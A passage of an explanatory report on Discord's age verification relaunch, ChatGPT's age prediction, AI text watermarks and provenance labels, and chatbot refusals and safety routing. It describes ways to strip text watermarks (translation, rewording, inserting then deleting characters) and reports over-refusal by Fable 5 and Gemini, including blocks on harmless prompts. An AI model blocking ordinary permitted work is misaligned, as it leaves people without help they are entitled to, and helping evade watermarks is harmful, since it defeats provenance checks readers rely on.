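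Discord would still obey age-check laws where they existed, but Vishnevskiy promised to do five things before expanding further:

1. Add more ways to confirm age, including credit cards.
2. Name every vendor, describe its practices, and accept facial age estimation only if it ran entirely on the device.
3. Create a spoiler channel, so that communities would no longer use age restrictions merely to hide plot details or political arguments.
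4. Publish a technical post on how the automatic system worked.
5. Report how many users Discord had asked to verify, which methods they used and how often the automatic system made a check unnecessary.

GamesRadar+, in *We've made mistakes Discord delays age verification rollout*, complained that Discord's list of promises contained very little real change and was mostly about transparency. This is mostly fair, since the second, fourth and fifth promises would mainly give users better information. That helps people with false beliefs and perhaps some of those who distrust the company, but the list offered nothing to people who did not want Discord to estimate their age at all.

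Vishnevskiy also wrote that over 90% of users would never need to verify their age. That is reassuring for the average user, but Discord had reported more than 200 million monthly users in its February 9 announcement. The figure could be accurate and still leave about 20 million people who would have to verify theirs.

The 90% figure also averages over users with very different chances of being asked for proof of age. Discord counted two groups among the 90%, people who never try to open restricted content or change the protected settings, and people who do try but whom its software recognizes as adults. To use invented numbers, if 20% of users tried and the software could not recognize 40% of those, Discord would ask only 8% of all users for proof, and its claim would be true. But it would ask 40% of the users who tried. An adult who uses age-restricted servers therefore cannot infer from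 the 90% figure that a request for proof is unlikely.

The figure did not apply everywhere either. Discord said that the law in the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil might not let it rely on its own estimates of users' ages, so any adult in those countries who wanted restricted content would have to verify their age through a vendor. Discord began age checks in Brazil on March 9, eight days before the country's law took effect. It still does not use its estimation model in the UK.

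### The September relaunch

On September 22, Discord published *Safer for Teens, Same Discord for Adults*, which Vishnevskiy opened by saying that more than 90% of users would not have to confirm their age. The next day, the company began automatically sorting accounts into adult, teen and "unconfirmed" groups, the last for accounts it knew too little about. It used signals such as the age of the account and the kinds of servers the user had joined. It said that it did not look at messages, calls or other content for this purpose, and that no single server determined the result.

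Adults placed in the adult group noticed no change. Teenagers and unconfirmed users could still send messages and join voice calls, but could not open restricted content or change the protected settings. An adult placed in the wrong group had several ways to correct the mistake. The table combines Discord's help page with the account of data flows in PCrisk's *Discord age verification explained*.

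| Method | What the user provides | Who handles it | What Discord receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video selfie | A short video of the face | Software on the user's device | Age group |
| ID scan | A government ID and a selfie | The vendors k-ID and Veratad | Age |
| Credit card | Card details | Stripe, by way of k-ID | Age group, or an inconclusive result |
| Google Wallet | A passport already stored in the wallet | Google Wallet | Age group and issuing country |
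| App store | Permission to share an age range | Apple or Google | Age range |
| AgeKey | A reusable passkey, set up with a selfie, ID or card | k-ID | Age group |

Discord kept its first promise. In February it planned to offer only a face estimate or an ID scan at launch, but people could now use a credit card or an app store's record instead. Gadget Review's *Discord Tests Wallet and Card Age Checks* reports that Discord tested the card and wallet checks in June and July. The options depend on region and device, so some users see fewer than the table lists.

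The company appears to have largely kept the second promise too. The help page describes each method, links to a list of vendors and their privacy standards, and says that facial age estimation runs entirely on the user's device. These are still the company's own descriptions, and users can't verify that a vendor has deleted their ID.

The other three promises are harder to confirm. Discord's FAQ repeats the promise to publish a technical post before expanding, but does not confirm that the company has done so. The relaunch post names some of the signals and repeats the privacy limits, but these were already public in February. Vishnevskiy also claimed an accuracy "matching what's possible with biometrics", but facial estimates are poor at telling 17-year-olds from young adults. The help pages do not confirm the spoiler channel or the promised statistics. Discord could not have had worldwide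 statistics before a worldwide launch, but it could have reported on the countries where checks were already running.

The GamesRadar+ article *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway* argued that much of the new system was exactly what Vishnevskiy had outlined in February. The core was the same: automatic sorting, restrictions for teenagers and a further check for adults whom the software failed to recognize. The biggest changes from the original announcement were the additional methods and the prominence of the automatic sorting. Discord delayed the measure, redesigned part of it and kept the rest, while governments were making age checks compulsory in more places.

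### Why the anger returned

The new launch also went badly. Zwiezen (2026) reported in *Discord's Second Attempt To Roll Out Age Verification Is Going Badly* that the software had put some users in the wrong group or in none, and had classified others as adults on one device and unconfirmed on another. On September 23, Discord's official account joked that it had launched "an extremely popular age assurance update" and that the update had bugs. Users who had lost access to parts of the service did not find the joke funny. A well-known creator of *Fallout* game videos called the company tone deaf and said he would probably close his servers and delete his account.

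These complaints were often accurate. Discord acknowledged the faults, said that a small percentage of accounts would be placed in the wrong group, and later reported that it had fixed the mismatch between devices. Even a 1% error rate would affect 2 million people out of 200 million users.

Betting advertisements added to the suspicion. Zwiezen and many other users began seeing them in the app just after the sorting started, and some people concluded that the age checks were for targeting advertisements. The timing alone does not establish why the betting advertisements appeared. Discord says that it does not use age-check results to target advertisements, and that the broad age ranges it offers to advertisers come from other signals, such as the age that users state. But it does use the results to keep adult advertisements away from teenagers. People are therefore right to think that their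 result affects which advertisements they may see, but wrong to think that advertisers can select them by it.

Seven months after Discord denied that its February plan required age verification for all users, Valentine (2026) still reported in *Discord relaunches controversial age verification policy for all users* that it had. The confusion is partly due to the phrase "age verification for all", which can mean either that Discord estimates everyone's age or that it asks everyone for proof. Discord now applies some form of age assurance to almost all users, estimating the age of nearly everyone outside a few countries, but it asks only a minority for proof.

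Discord explained itself better in September and users were angry again, but this doesn't rule out misunderstanding as the original problem, because too much else had changed between the two launches. Users were now reacting to a product they could use, not just a plan. They had more ways to prove their age, and some had bugs to deal with. The joke and the advertisements also gave them new reasons to be annoyed. Killian (2026), in *Discord Pushes Age Checks With AI Facial Scans Despite User Resistance*, adds that there had been further breaches at age-verification providers since February, which strengthened users' argument against the checks. The article also reports that a Texas law on age checks in app stores had taken effect in June, so Discord had a better argument for requiring them.

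The amount of protest is also hard to compare, because the February record includes a surge in searches and the September record consists mostly of individual posts. Nobody surveyed the same users at both times about what they believed or whether they objected. Perhaps the clearer explanation worked but the bugs canceled out the benefit, or perhaps the explanation made almost no difference.

The content of the complaints is somewhat more informative than their number. By late September, most adult users could see that they weren't being asked for a face scan, but users still complained about errors, tone, data and the principle of age checks. That suggests false belief was only part of the problem in February too, as Vishnevskiy conceded at the time. In his September post he went further and, as GamesRadar+ reported, called the controversy over biometrics and IDs rightful because laws were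 moving toward "a more gated internet".

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses account activity to infer which ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The support page that OpenAI updated on October 7, 2026, also mentions the topics a user often discusses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026). Discord's age check does not consider what users talk about, if its documentation is accurate, so a person who believes that it does is mistaken, although the same belief would be correct about ChatGPT.

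The prediction now matters more than it did at first. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a more restricted version for every user it can detect is under 18. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot would not use romantic language or imply that it had feelings. According to IT之家, the teen version also limits violent, sexual and romantic role-play, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty ideals.

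OpenAI acknowledges that the system can put adults in the teen version, even if they gave a birth date when they signed up. To get out, they have to send a live selfie or an ID to Persona, the vendor that Discord had rejected after its British test. Only adults whom the software misclassifies have to do this.

The base rate matters here too. In another invented example, 10% of a million accounts belong to minors, and the software detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so one flagged user in three would be an adult, even though the software was right about 95% of adults. Any service used by far more adults than children will have this difficulty. If OpenAI makes the software more cautious about flagging adults, it will miss more teenagers.

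Criticism after the August launch came largely from people who wanted stronger protection. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Bonifacic (2026) reported their view that OpenAI had to prove it could be trusted before such products were excused from scrutiny. These experts doubted that OpenAI would protect children, much as Discord's critics doubted that Discord would protect their data.

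The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version appeared. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, described accounts on which testers talked at length about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. In one test, the tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent. OpenAI sent no alert to a parent, even after conversations lasting an hour. Some other protections worked. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, also reported the results on October 7, the day OpenAI updated its support page.

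Better age prediction would not fix the missed alerts. But the missed alerts weaken the case for asking misclassified adults to accept the inconvenience, because that case depends on the teen version protecting teenagers. Fowler wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the faults. If OpenAI enforced that limit with its present age prediction, an adult wrongly flagged as a teenager would lose the whole service, rather than only some kinds of content, until Persona confirmed their age.

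## Case record: watermarks and labels on AI-generated content

OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but held it back for years. It announced one for its European users in October 2026, only after EU law had made marking compulsory. Apple and Discord learned what people thought of their plans by announcing them, but OpenAI surveyed the public and its own users first. Whether those users misunderstood watermarks depends on what a watermark can detect and how often it is wrong.

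### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Often several words would do. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses many choices like this to leave a pattern.

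Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a simple version:

1. The developer chooses a secret key.
2. Before each new word, the software combines the key with the preceding text and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, called γ. The lists change from word to word.
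3. The software slightly raises the score of every green word, then picks a word as usual. This can tip the choice from "grey" to "overcast", but it is too weak to bring in a word that makes no sense.
4. To check a text later, a detector uses the key to rebuild the list for each position and counts the green words.

Someone who writes without the watermark will use green words at about the rate γ, simply by chance. If a text has *T* words and *g* of them are green, the detector's score is:

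z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top line is the number of green words beyond what chance would give, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number. With 200 words, 130 of them green, and γ = 0.5:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

If scores followed a bell curve exactly, about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score this high. An exact count that treats each word as a coin toss gives about one in 75,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a detector that flags every score above 4 would wrongly flag about 3 texts in 100,000. The real rate can be higher, partly because people repeat phrases, and the detector can then count the same chance matches twice. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that tests based on this score produce more false positives than the formula predicts.

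Short texts are also hard to check because, under the same formula, they score lower. With the same share of green words, a 50-word text would score only 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 60 would score at least that high. Some texts also leave the model little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't steer the model toward a green word.

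Editing also weakens the pattern. If someone replaces a quarter of the words in the 200-word example, the new words will be green only half the time, and the score will drop to about 3.2. The actual score will be even lower, because each green list depends on the words before it, so changing one word also changes the list used to check the next.

OpenAI's new watermark, textGrain, has the same weaknesses. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%.

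Newer watermarking methods avoid favoring particular words overall. In a simplified example, a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely, but a detector with the right key can still identify which word the key favored at each choice.

### Signed metadata and visible labels

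A text watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying and pasting, while provenance metadata is a separate record attached to a file. Most large developers follow a standard for these records called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record states which tool made or changed the file, and its cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the record shows that an AI tool generated an image of a caterpillar and that a user later added a Santa hat.

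OpenAI wrote that signed metadata has no false positives, which is true in the sense that an ordinary photo will not acquire a valid OpenAI signature by accident. But the metadata is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, converts the file or uploads it to a site that strips metadata, so its absence proves very little. OpenAI therefore also puts SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, into the pixels of its images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot and that the metadata can hold more information.

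Platforms can generate visible labels automatically from metadata, but these labels can mislead viewers even when the metadata is correct. Suppose a photographer takes a real picture and uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust, and the metadata records an AI edit. If a platform turns that record into the label "Made with AI", many viewers will think the whole scene is artificial. A photographer who complains about this understands the label, and it is the viewers whom the platform has misled. More precise wording would fix this, although experiments on AI labels suggest that trust depends on more than wording.

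### The watermark OpenAI did not release

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. Internal documents described it as 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. Willison (2024), a software developer who quoted the article on his blog, thought two surveys from April 2023 were the key to the delay. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed expected detection to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

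These results are compatible because teachers, editors and readers would get most of the benefit of detection, while people who write with ChatGPT would bear most of the risk.

OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It said it had put images and audio first because they carried higher risks. Its text watermark remained effective after local changes, but anyone could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character after every word and then deleting the characters. The last method would work on any watermark whose pattern depends on the preceding text, because deleting the characters changes what comes before every word. OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

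OpenAI's technical reasons for waiting were sound, as the textGrain results confirm. But its statement did not mention the users it might lose, and a company has an obvious motive to leave that out. The technical problems also seem not to have been decisive on their own. When OpenAI announced textGrain, it still warned of missed watermarks and false positives, and rewording still removed the mark. The most important change was that European law now required a watermark. Without the law, OpenAI might have kept waiting for a better method, or for its rivals to move first.

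### What 99.9% does and does not establish

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human writing, checking a million human essays will produce 1,000 false accusations. Subtracting OpenAI's 99.9% from 100% does not give this error rate. If "99.9% effective" means that the detector catches 99.9% of watermarked texts, the other 0.1% are watermarked texts that it misses. The share of human essays it flags is a separate figure, since a detector that flagged every text would catch all the watermarked ones and also flag every human essay.

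A useful claim about a detector therefore needs both a detection rate and a false positive rate. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which introduced the French developer's own watermark on December 2, 2026, reports that the detector catches 91–95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The operator can choose the false positive rate by moving the threshold, but a stricter threshold misses more marked texts. For a million human essays, the 1% target in OpenAI's textGrain tests would mean 10,000 false accusations, and the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated would mean 30.

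Any such detector will produce some false accusations, so the 69% of users who expected them were right to expect some. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that even a low false positive rate would add up over large volumes of text. Users would have been wrong only if they thought an honest writer was likely to be accused, and the survey figure does not measure how many thought so.

Some of them may also have had a different technology in mind. Most AI detectors work without a key, by looking for typical AI phrasing, which people also use. OpenAI had a detector of this kind in 2023 and shelved it, according to Information Age. Someone who judged watermarks by those detectors would have overestimated the risk, and a clear explanation might have helped.

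### The wish not to be detected

The threat by users to use ChatGPT less makes much more sense for people whose text the detector would flag correctly than for honest writers who fear a false accusation. Giving up ChatGPT does not protect an honest writer, because a teacher can run any student's essay through the detector.

Some of those people were presumably cheating, and understanding the watermark better would only give them more reason to leave. Others had used ChatGPT openly or harmlessly, perhaps to polish an essay in their second language, but could expect a teacher to treat the flag as proof of cheating. Anthropic says its own watermark cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". In these cases, it is the teacher who needs to understand that a correct flag does not prove cheating.

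The survey did not separate these groups, and some respondents may also have objected to watermarks on principle or expected them to make the writing worse. The 30% and the 69% should not be added together as a measure of how many people fear false accusation. People answering a company's survey can easily say they fear an unfair charge, but few will volunteer that they want to avoid being caught.

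### Claude's watermark and the idea of hidden characters

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its new models would mark their text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI law, quoted the notice on August 11. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that public relations staff who used Claude only to clean up, translate or format a press release could leave an AI signature in it. Axios based this partly on Anthropic's statement that proofreading alone might leave a detectable mark.

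On August 14 Anthropic published its longer explanation, which answered questions it had received. It said the watermark adds no hidden characters, carries no information about the user, costs nothing extra and does not reduce quality. To support the claim about quality, it cited a Google DeepMind test on live Gemini chatbot traffic, in which users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers did not differ significantly. It also said the corrections from light proofreading might be too few for the watermark to be detected.

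The green-list formula supports that last point. If Claude changes ten words in a 200-word passage and all ten are green, the passage will contain about 105 green words and score only 0.7. A translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. The warning about press releases was therefore right about translation but exaggerated for proofreading. Readers could hardly have known this from the notice, and Anthropic's current support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, still lists proofreading and translation together as uses that can leave a mark.

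樊 reports another common belief, that a text watermark consists of hidden spaces or special symbols. This is wrong for both textGrain and Claude's watermark. Someone who believes it may delete every odd character from a text and think the mark is gone.

The belief has some basis, though. Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that a developer could easily mark text with characters that look alike but have different computer codes, for example by changing every third space. He had noticed unusual spaces in text copied from ChatGPT and wondered whether they were such a mark, although plenty of human writing contains them too. He also writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used a look-alike apostrophe to tag suspicious requests from Chinese users, a practice Anthropic later dropped. The apostrophe tagged requests rather than Claude's answers, so its use does not contradict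 Anthropic's denial. But a user who knew about it would have some reason to want evidence beyond that denial.

Outsiders cannot easily detect a watermark without its key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do this with Claude. This kind of watermark makes the choice between equally good words depend on the text just before it, so Desyatirikov asked the model thousands of times to write a long number and then pick one of four fruits. Ten early versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1. In a redesigned version, Fable's choice of fruit shifted with the last digit of the number, while two Claude models without a declared watermark showed no such shift.

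However, the result was inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more than others. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size. A watermark is therefore the most likely cause, but it took months of work to establish even that.

The promise that the watermark cannot identify users is even harder to check. It is plausible if Anthropic uses the same key for everyone, but a developer could in principle give each customer a different key, and the watermark would then show whose account had produced a text. If Anthropic's description is accurate, anyone who thinks Claude's watermark already identifies users this way is mistaken. The worry that a government will one day demand it concerns a future use that the technology would allow.

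### What the law requires and what companies use

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them as artificial. The duty began on August 2, 2026, with an exception for very short text, and developers had until December 2 to make older models comply. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains that a separate duty to disclose AI text to readers generally covers only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. That duty does not apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. An email polished by ChatGPT therefore does not need a visible label.

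California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time. It covers images, video and audio but not text. Large developers must embed a hidden disclosure in such content, let users add a visible one and provide a free detection tool. China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text. They generally require both a visible notice and metadata, and platforms must check for the metadata and label content that contains it.

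The main developers now use these marks:

| Company | Text | Images, audio and other files |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID, worldwide | Signed metadata on supported files |
| OpenAI | textGrain, by default for eligible EU users and optional for software developers elsewhere | Signed metadata and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio |
| Google | SynthID | SynthID on images, audio and video |

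Anthropic has extended its text watermark to its older models, although on six of them the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings. Anyone can check an image for OpenAI's or Anthropic's metadata, but both companies restrict their text detectors to approved organizations. OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Restricting access probably prevents some careless accusations, but a student accused by a university on the basis of a watermark cannot run the same test. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists five criteria for a good marking technique, including access to the detector and how easily people can interpret the result correctly.

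The companies also differ in where they apply the marks. Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. OpenAI limited its default to the EU, which it said would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", according to Rijo. In 2023, ChatGPT users were asked to imagine that ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival did not. Outside the EU, Claude now marks its text and ChatGPT by default does not, so someone who wants unmarked text has a reason to choose ChatGPT.

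## Case record: chatbot refusals and safety routing

Companies usually release chatbots with refusals already built in, and people learn the rules by running into them. A user sees that an answer is missing, or suddenly worse, and has to guess why. Users can easily guess wrong, but they have also discovered measures this way that a company had barely mentioned.

### How a refusal arises

The oldest method is to train the model to decline dangerous requests, so the same model writes both the refusals and all other responses. The developer rewards the model for declining, and it generalizes from those examples, sometimes badly.

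A *classifier* is a separate, smaller AI system that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff updated one. They rewrote the rules about allowed and blocked content, asked experts to comment, produced training examples from the rules, then retrained and tested the classifier. Some checks run in stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 has a probe that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) on every request and passes anything suspicious to a further check.

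Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that outside testers found the model's security classifiers reacting to the broader pattern of an operation, not just to risky keywords. Many users instead imagine a list of forbidden words. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that saved memory, files and web search results can also trigger a block, not only what the user types.

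A request that triggers safety routing may still get an answer. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines refusals with rerouting in its coding tool, Codex. The model refuses clearly malicious requests, and classifiers reroute suspicious ones to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at hacking. If an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI may reroute all its requests.

A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to comply or refuse based on the request. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it moved to *safe completions*, a training method based on whether the answer is safe. A student who asks how an explosive works might get the general chemistry without quantities or assembly steps. This gives people with innocent reasons something useful, but they depend on the model to tell them that it left something out.

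### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. Harmless requests score 0 on average, and harmful ones score 3. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups' scores overlap.

| Block at a score of | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
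|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | about 1,350 | 27% |
| 2 | 159 | about 22,700 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 23 | about 158,500 | 0.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 stops 341 more harmful requests and blocks about 63 more harmless ones for each of them. Lowering it again, from 2 to 1, stops only 136 more, at a cost of about 1,000 harmless requests each. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, and *h*(*t*) and *d*(*t*) are the heights of the harmless and harmful curves at threshold *t*, a small reduction in the threshold blocks this many extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one:

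((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*h*(*t*) / *d*(*t*))

When harmful requests are rare, lowering the blocking threshold blocks many harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. A developer should keep lowering it only while missing that harmful request would do more damage than the needless blocks. Annoying 1,000 people may be justified to stop a request that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not to stop one that could only produce a rude poem.

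The same tradeoff appears in Anthropic's published tests. Without standing instructions, Fable 5 gave unsafe answers to 3.06% of harmful test prompts and refused 0.01% of harmless ones. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds such instructions, unsafe answers fell to 1.49% and refusals of harmless prompts rose to 0.49%.

### Early over-refusal and Gemini's images of people

In 2023 people shared examples of chatbots refusing to explain how to "kill" a stuck computer program. In February 2024 the art studio Brain released Goody-2, a parody chatbot that refused every request on ethical grounds. The people making these jokes mostly understood the problem, which was that the models reacted to a request's wording rather than to any likely harm.

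Google's trouble that month was more serious, because users thought they saw a political motive. Its Gemini chatbot had been able to draw people for about three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users got images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini apparently would not draw white people. Critics called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024). Elon Musk accused it of "racist, anti-civilisational programming" (Eastern Mirror, 2024).

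Google paused the feature, and the next day its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), admitting that some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". He gave two causes, both quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google wanted it to refuse to generate pictures of any group.

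This explanation confirmed part of the accusation, that someone at Google had deliberately steered Gemini toward diversity. Users could not tell from the pictures whether Google had intended Gemini to depict Nazis as Black, which is very unlikely. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that critics disagreed about the motive, with some blaming a bias in Google's culture and others seeing a good-faith mistake. Google's account of the refusals is less complete, since general caution does not explain why people noticed them mainly for white subjects.

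Someone who fully believed Raghavan's post could still object to Google adjusting the race of people in pictures without being asked. Google stopped generating images of people altogether, rather than just removing the adjustment, and restored the feature to some paying users in late August.

### ChatGPT's emotional conversations

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded the return of GPT-4o, an older model they had grown attached to, so those who went back to it were watching closely for any change. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, says that on September 27 users reported technical data showing that ChatGPT was sending some of their messages to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", whichever model they had picked.

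Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing the next day, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users could not turn the routing off and could not easily tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". The users were right that ChatGPT was overriding their choice of model. Whether the substitute was worse depends on what they wanted. A more careful model can be safer for a person in crisis but less enjoyable for someone who liked GPT-4o's manner.

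OpenAI had partly disclosed this on September 2, when it announced routing for moments of "acute distress", but Turley's description covered any emotional conversation, as The Decoder pointed out. Even a careful reader of the earlier announcement would have been surprised when ChatGPT switched models during an ordinary talk about a breakup. Extending the routing this way is like lowering a classifier's threshold. Because emotional conversations are common and acute crises are rare, most of the people affected were probably in no danger. ChatGPT also identified the model only when asked, which was little help to users who had no reason to ask.

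Other users understood the system and objected to it anyway. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports complaints that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Two weeks earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to "treat our adult users like adults".

Turley defended the routing, and OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve it. On October 3 it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize distress better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work, which involved more than 170 mental health experts, cut poor responses by 65–80%. The update addressed the danger the routing was meant to reduce but did not give adults the choice they had asked for.

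OpenAI was more open about routing in Codex. It warned developers and security professionals that its checks might affect legitimate work while it adjusted them. By April 2026, according to Vaughan, Codex displayed a notice whenever it rerouted a request, and the logs recorded which model had answered.

### Biology and security filters in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using a model's answers to train a competitor). If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would see a notice. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had made the classifiers cautious and they would sometimes flag harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

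Complaints began within hours. Silicon Canals reported that journalists had triggered the biology classifier with questions with no plausible connection to weapons. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation, who said Anthropic's programming tool switched him to Opus 4.8 in "essentially every session", including one in which he had typed only "hello!"

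The blocks on ordinary biology were intentional. Anthropic later wrote that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because building a precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anyone who thought the biology classifier was malfunctioning was therefore probably wrong, although the blocks did cause them problems. Nobody intended to block "hello". Saved information about Famulare's work might have triggered the classifier, or the classifier may have been faulty.

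The security classifier became stricter before it improved. On June 12 the US government restricted Fable 5 over a report that researchers had got past its safeguards, and Anthropic took the model offline. It came back on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards* suggested the model "might just be Opus 4.8 in a mask". This was true for blocked security requests but exaggerated for most other work, though outsiders would have had trouble proving the exaggeration. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus.

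In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer switches. Most health and classroom questions now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not, so Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on the model.

The 85% figure doesn't show whether the update reduced safety. In the threshold example, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 also cuts needless blocks by about 86%, but the classifier then misses 159 harmful requests instead of 23. A better classifier could make the same cut without missing more harmful requests. If harmful requests scored 4 on average instead of 3, it would still miss only 23 at a threshold of 2. Anthropic says that its classifier became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and that it checked that the new version still generally triggers on dangerous material.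 It did not publish a rate of missed harmful requests with the announcement.

### Misread error rates

Anthropic's published figures count different things, and people have confused them.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% and 0.49% | Harmless test prompts on sensitive subjects that Fable 5 refused, without and with the app's instructions | How often it switched models, if Opus then answered |
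| Less than 5% | Sessions with at least one switch, whether justified or not | How often harmless requests in a given field cause a switch |
| About 85% | The fall in biology switches after the August update | How many switches remain |

SecurityBrief quotes a security practitioner who said that Anthropic had reported a "roughly 5% false-positive rate", but that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often in the practitioner's own tests. The practitioner misread Anthropic's figure, which was not a false-positive rate. Like Discord's 90% figure, it was an average over all users, so a security team could still trigger the classifier much more often, and the practitioner's account of the tests is probably right.

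Silicon Canals made a worse mistake. It quoted Anthropic as saying that the safeguards triggered in more than 95% of sessions, but Anthropic's announcement says that more than 95% of sessions involve no switch. Readers of the article would have thought the model almost unusable.

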